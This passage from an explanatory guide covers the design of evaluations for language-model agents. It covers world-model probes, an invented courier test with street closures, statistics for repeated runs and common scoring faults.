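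The researchers found a similar problem in a network trained to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in new solar systems. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, rather than Newton's law, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

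These results can be consistent with the accurate boards that probes found in Othello-GPT, because the tests measure different things. The edits show that a network uses the board to predict legal moves. The invented tasks test whether the board is also what the network most easily builds on when it learns something else. A network could pass the first test and fail the second, for example if a few training examples are easier to fit using legal moves than using the whole board. A low score on the invented tasks is therefore good evidence that a network won't readily reuse a world model, but not that it lacks one.

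### What to do when the results disagree

The table covers the four possible combinations, assuming that the probe has passed the basic checks.

| Results | Example | Explanations still open | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe finds a map, and the agent passes | Othello-GPT trained on random games | The agent uses the map, or it passes with stored responses and the map plays no part | Edit the map so that a different move is right, and compare the effect with random edits |
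| The probe finds a map, but the agent fails | The taxi network trained on random walks | The agent doesn't use the map, loses its place on it, plans badly, or hasn't updated it after the change | Run the probe during the failures, then correct the map or the agent's position and see whether it recovers |
| The probe finds little, but the agent passes | Othello-GPT with linear probes for black and white | The map has another format or is in another layer, the agent gets it from its prompt or a tool, or stored responses are enough | Try other labels and layers, remove outside sources, and choose changes that make the stored responses wrong |
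| The probe finds little, and the agent fails | The taxi network trained on shortest paths, at most intersections | The agent has no map, or it has one that the probe can't read and fails for another reason | Give the agent an explicit map and its position, and check whether it can then find a route |

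## How should such a test be designed for a language-model agent?

A good design can rule out many of those explanations before anyone runs the agent. The steps below follow an example in which a language-model agent directs a courier through a town, one street at a time, to deliver a parcel. A street closes partway through some of the deliveries. The example and all its results are invented.

### State the claim and its rivals

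The tester should state a specific claim, such as that an agent with a full street map uses it to find another way when it learns that a street on its route has closed. "The agent can plan" is too vague to test. The tester should also write down how an agent could succeed without using the map this way.

For example, the agent might head towards the customer and turn aside at obstacles. This would deliver most parcels in a town laid out as a regular grid, but would often fail in towns where the only remaining route starts by leading away from the customer, so the test needs plenty of the second kind. The tester can turn this rival explanation into a short program and run it on the same tasks. If the program delivers 80% of the parcels, a language model's score of 85% is only weak evidence of planning.

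### Fix where the map is

The delivery test lists every street in the prompt, so it measures how well the agent uses a map it already has. To test a map the agent builds for itself, the tester would leave out the list and let the agent explore and take notes first. To test a map stored in the model's weights, the tester could use a real city and provide no map, though the agent would still have to learn about the closure from its input.

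If the claim is about the model rather than the whole agent, the tester should remove any route planner and any other tool that gives the answer away. The tester should also remove permission to run code, because a program that finds the shortest route takes only a few lines. In their simulated Hong Kong, Ju and colleagues withheld even the remaining distance to the destination, which an agent could have used to get there by trial and error, without a map.

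### Generate fresh tasks with a solver

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recommend generating tasks from adjustable templates instead of relying on a fixed set, partly because agents can look up published answers online. For the delivery test, a program draws a new town for each task. A solver, which here is an ordinary shortest-route program, then keeps the town only if it meets these conditions:

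- There is one shortest route from the depot to the customer.
- A street on that route can close after the courier sets off and still leave another way through.
- The courier can finish the new route within the step limit.

The solver also saves the length of the best new route, which the tester needs later for scoring.

Zhu and colleagues also designed the network of tools first when they built ToolMaze, and they added a useful check. After one language model wrote the user's request, a second tried to reconstruct the network from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the reconstruction matched. This helps catch requests that are missing a necessary detail. Where no solver exists, people can do the checking, as they did in the Hong Kong simulation.

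### Choose the change, its timing and the announcement

Each delivery task has three versions. In one, no street closes. In the other two, a notice after the courier's third move names a closed street, either on the planned route or well away from it. The notice is worded the same way in both, so the off-route closure shows how much the notice itself distracts the agent.

The tester can't be sure which route the agent has planned. Having only one shortest route helps, but some agents will stray from it. A cleaner method is to save the run after the third move and continue it from identical copies, one for each version of the test. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used the same principle to study how agents respond to failed tool calls. They presented an error in different ways after an identical history, so earlier events couldn't explain any difference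 in the next action.

The delivery test announces the closure because the claim is about planning, not about noticing the change. An unannounced version would need to give the agent a way to detect the closure. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that sends a request and gets only a timeout in reply. Resending could duplicate a payment if the first request went through, but is necessary if it didn't. The timeout looks the same in both cases, so better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. The tester can let the agent look up what happened, or make repeated requests harmless. Similarly, a courier who reaches an unannounced barrier should be able to tell it apart from a move that failed at random.

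### Fix the tools, reasoning budget and step limit

Every version should use the same model, tools, instructions, reasoning budget and software for running the model. The software can change the results even when no tools fail. In ToolMaze tests without tool failures, Woo and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B passed 24% of runs with llama.cpp, a widely used program, and 82% with their own program.

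The step limit should account for the extra moves a detour takes. Suppose the original route takes 10 moves and the best route after the closure takes 16. With a limit of 18, the agent has eight moves to spare without the closure and only two with it. An agent that always wastes four moves would fail only with the closure, because of the limit, however well it replanned. The tester can allow the same number of spare moves in each version, or set a limit high enough that it rarely matters.

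A tester should use the temperature that people will use in practice and deal with random variation by repeating runs. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks and found that the success rate varied from run to run even at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature also changed the performance they were measuring, since one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

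### Decide the scores in advance

| Score | How to calculate it in the delivery test |
|---|---|
| Success | The parcel arrives within the step limit and the courier never uses the closed street |
| Extra cost | Moves made after the notice, divided by the fewest possible from that point, minus 1 |
| Time to detection | In an unannounced version, moves from the first evidence of the closure to the first action or statement that takes it into account |
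| Repeated attempts | Number of times the agent tries the closed street after learning about it |
| Broken constraints | Number of violations of other instructions, such as "do not cross private land" |

An agent that keeps trying the closed street is still following its old plan. One that avoids the street but takes a much longer route than necessary has dropped the plan and is searching badly. Both agents might have the same success rate.

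An agent's average step count is easy to misread if it covers only successful runs. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested models in a grid game whose conditions changed during play. On the smallest maps, GPT-5 mini averaged 23.2 steps and GPT-5.2 averaged 35.1, but these averages exclude lost games. GPT-5 mini won 34% of its games and GPT-5.2 won 48%, so GPT-5 mini may look efficient partly because it won only the shorter ones. Comparing the two on maps that both completed would be fairer.

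A tester should also report both the average and the median, because the average can differ greatly from a typical run. When Xu and colleagues altered the inputs to one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a few very long runs raised the average token use of its successful runs by 73%, while the median hardly changed.

A test should score broken constraints separately, as with the insulin delivery in STT-Arena. Wang records whether the agent acted correctly separately from whether it reached the requested state, so an agent that safely refuses to continue can still count as correct. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious one.

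The tester should also decide, before seeing the results, whether to report losses in percentage points or as a share of the original score. In AgentPerturb, APEX-Agents had the larger average loss in points, but Toolathlon had the larger loss as a share of the original scores. A tester who chose the measure afterward could claim that either one was affected more. Woo and colleagues reduced this freedom by fixing their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, and they put part of the plan in a public registry.

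### Calculate the effect of the closure

Suppose the delivery agent attempts 60 tasks five times in each version, for a total of 900 runs.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No closure | 90% |
| Closure off the planned route | 86% |
| Closure on the planned route | 61% |

The important comparison is between 86% and 61%, because the agent received a closure notice in both versions. The loss beyond what distraction causes is therefore 25 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the new route being longer or harder to find, which the tester could measure with a fourth version that gives the agent the altered map from the start.

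To see how precise the 25 points are, the tester calculates one difference for each task. If the agent succeeds in all five runs of a task when the closure is off the route and in two of five when it is on the route, the difference is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The average of the 60 differences is 0.25. Suppose their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from task to task, is 0.4. The standard error of the average is then

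0.4 / √60 ≈ 0.052

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about plus or minus 10 points. The closure probably costs the agent between 15 and 35 points in towns of this kind.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using paired differences like these whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model under two conditions. Some towns are hard with or without a closure, and subtracting a town's score in one condition from its score in the other removes much of that shared difficulty. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses a very similar design, with three conditions, fifteen tasks and five repetitions, and also treats the task as the unit of analysis.

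### Why 300 runs are not 300 independent results

A tester who treated all 300 runs in each version as independent would calculate the standard error as

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 300 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 0.035

and get an interval of about plus or minus 7 points. This is too narrow, because five runs of the same task share the same town and the same closure.

In an extreme case, the closure might always cause failure in 15 of the towns and make no difference in the other 45. The average loss would again be 25 points. Running every task 50 times would produce 3,000 runs per version, and the interval from the independent-runs formula would shrink to about plus or minus 2 points. But the tester would still have seen only 60 towns, and would know no more about how common it is for a closure to cause failure in a town.

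An agent can get the same result on most tasks each time it repeats them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35.

It is easy to miscalculate the standard error by dividing by the total number of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does this in one formula, although a later formula correctly separates variation between tasks from variation between runs. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make the correction automatically.

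Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 7 points, which is too narrow for new towns and too wide if the tester cares only about these 60. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The squared standard deviation in the delivery test is 0.16. Suppose 0.13 of this comes from real differences between towns and 0.03 from luck in the runs. For these 60 towns, only the 0.03 counts, and the interval is about plus or minus 4 points. For new towns, the full 0.16 counts, and the interval is plus or minus 10 points.

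Even the wider interval covers only towns generated by the same program, so it doesn't estimate how the agent would do in a real city.

### Choose between more tasks and more runs

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks gives a more precise average. The variance of the average is

B/n + W/(nk)

where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of runs per task, B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of one task. In the delivery test, B is 0.13 and W is 0.15, because averaging over five runs reduces W to the 0.03 above. The table shows what the same 300 runs per version could achieve.

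| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | ±16 |
| 60 | 5 | ±10 |
| 300 | 1 | ±6 |

If a program can easily generate towns, 300 tasks with one run each would measure the average loss best. Repeating runs on the same task helps measure how consistent the agent is. A success rate of 61% could mean that the agent always succeeds in 61% of towns and never in the rest, or that it has a 61% chance in every town. If each town were run five times, the agent would succeed every time in 61% of towns in the first case, but in only about 8% in the second. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

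The tester can run a small pilot first to estimate how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the full test needs about 126 tasks, each with five runs per version, for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 10 points. With the 60 tasks in the example, a loss that small could easily go undetected.

### Ways the test can go wrong

**No feasible alternative.** If the closure leaves no way through, every agent fails the task, and so does the solver. Chance events can cause the same problem less visibly. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe their grid games as solvable, but the player needs three keys and the default map contains only two. The third must come from a hidden cell or from a special tile that, under the right conditions, produces a key half the time. Bad luck could leave even a perfect player without enough keys. The best model won half its games on the smallest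 maps, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many a perfect player would have won.

An error message can give away the detour the agent is supposed to work out, as in "Mill Lane is closed, use Bridge Street." The tester can check for this by shortening the message to "Mill Lane is closed" and seeing whether success falls sharply. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50.

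The position of a message can matter as much as its content. In Woo and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors that it could not fix. It stopped only 2% of the time when the researchers replaced the failed call with a note telling it to stop and inform the user, but it always stopped when they kept the failed call and added the same note afterwards. A tester who presents the closure in only one way may be measuring the agent's response to that presentation.

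The program that closes a street might also accidentally change the map's format, for example by listing the streets in a different order. If it does the same for closures off the route, success will fall there too, which is another reason to include that version. An unrelated fault in the setup can also look like an effect of the change. In one of Woo and colleagues' experiments, their error-handling software seemed to lower a coding agent's pass rate by 67 points even when no tool had failed. Some folder names had in fact broken the agent's file paths, and the effect disappeared when they renamed the folders.

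An agent may have memorised the tasks if it does better on them than on newly generated ones that the solver rates as equally hard, or if it gives a correct route before it has received enough information to find one. Neither sign is conclusive, but a new set of towns is easy to generate, and testing the agent on it resolves most doubts about memorisation.

If a search tool is doing the planning, the agent succeeds mostly in runs where it called the tool or wrote its own search program, and much less often when the tester removes that option. The tester therefore needs to log every tool call and any code the agent ran.

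**Baseline scores can be too low or too high.** If the agent delivers hardly any parcels with every street open, the test has the same problem as the long trips in Hong Kong. Low scores can also distort comparisons between kinds of failure. In ToolMaze, replacing an error message with a plausible wrong output lowered recovery much less when the failure was permanent than when it was temporary. Zhu and colleagues point out that recovery from permanent errors was already low and had less room to fall.

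A test can also be too easy. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum when tools failed with a probability of 20%, so the test barely distinguished between them. The tester can use a pilot to adjust the difficulty, but should then collect new baseline runs. If the tester keeps only the tasks that the agent solved in the pilot and reuses those runs as the baseline, lucky successes will make the drop in performance under perturbation look larger than it is.

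Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a customer-service test with a faulty scoring function. The function worked out the correct final database and left it in place of the agent's. As a result, Chen's separate scoring program, which ran after each session, often found the correct database even when the agent had made mistakes. Correcting this across 4,320 runs lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first.

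The tester can catch many such faults by scoring runs whose results are already known. In the delivery test, the solver's new route should pass, while a route through the closed street and a courier who never leaves the depot should both fail. Chen also tested a set of checks by inserting 63 faults into scoring software, and the checks detected 56 of them.

### When to add a probe

Suppose the tester sees in the logs that the delivery agent often walks up to the closed street long after the notice. The agent may have lost track of the closure, or it may remember the closure but be unable to find another route. Before training a probe, the tester can try a simpler check, such as repeating the notice before every move. If the success rate rises from 61% to nearly 86%, the agent was probably losing track of the closure.

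A probe is worth adding when tests like this one cannot distinguish between two explanations and the tester has access to the model's weights. It is unnecessary if the tester only wants to know whether the agent copes with closures well enough to be used.

For each move, the tester should record the courier's true position, which streets are open, the move the agent chose, and the best move on both the old map and the new one. For the probe, the tester should also record the model's internal activity from several layers at fixed points, such as the end of the notice and just before each move. These records should cover all versions of the task and include failed runs, since the probe is meant to explain the failures. In many of the tasks, the best move should differ between the old and new maps. Otherwise, a probe that reads the agent's next move can't show which map the agent is using.

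The probe needs the usual safeguards, including testing on whole towns held out from its training. If the probe can detect whether the agent represents a street as open, the tester can change that internal record from "closed" to "open" and see whether the agent heads for the street again.

The tester doesn't have to store all this activity during the test. Passing the exact text of a run back through the same model recreates the activity almost perfectly, provided the text includes the agent's reasoning and every tool result. Running the task again won't work, because repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens (Bjarnason et al.).
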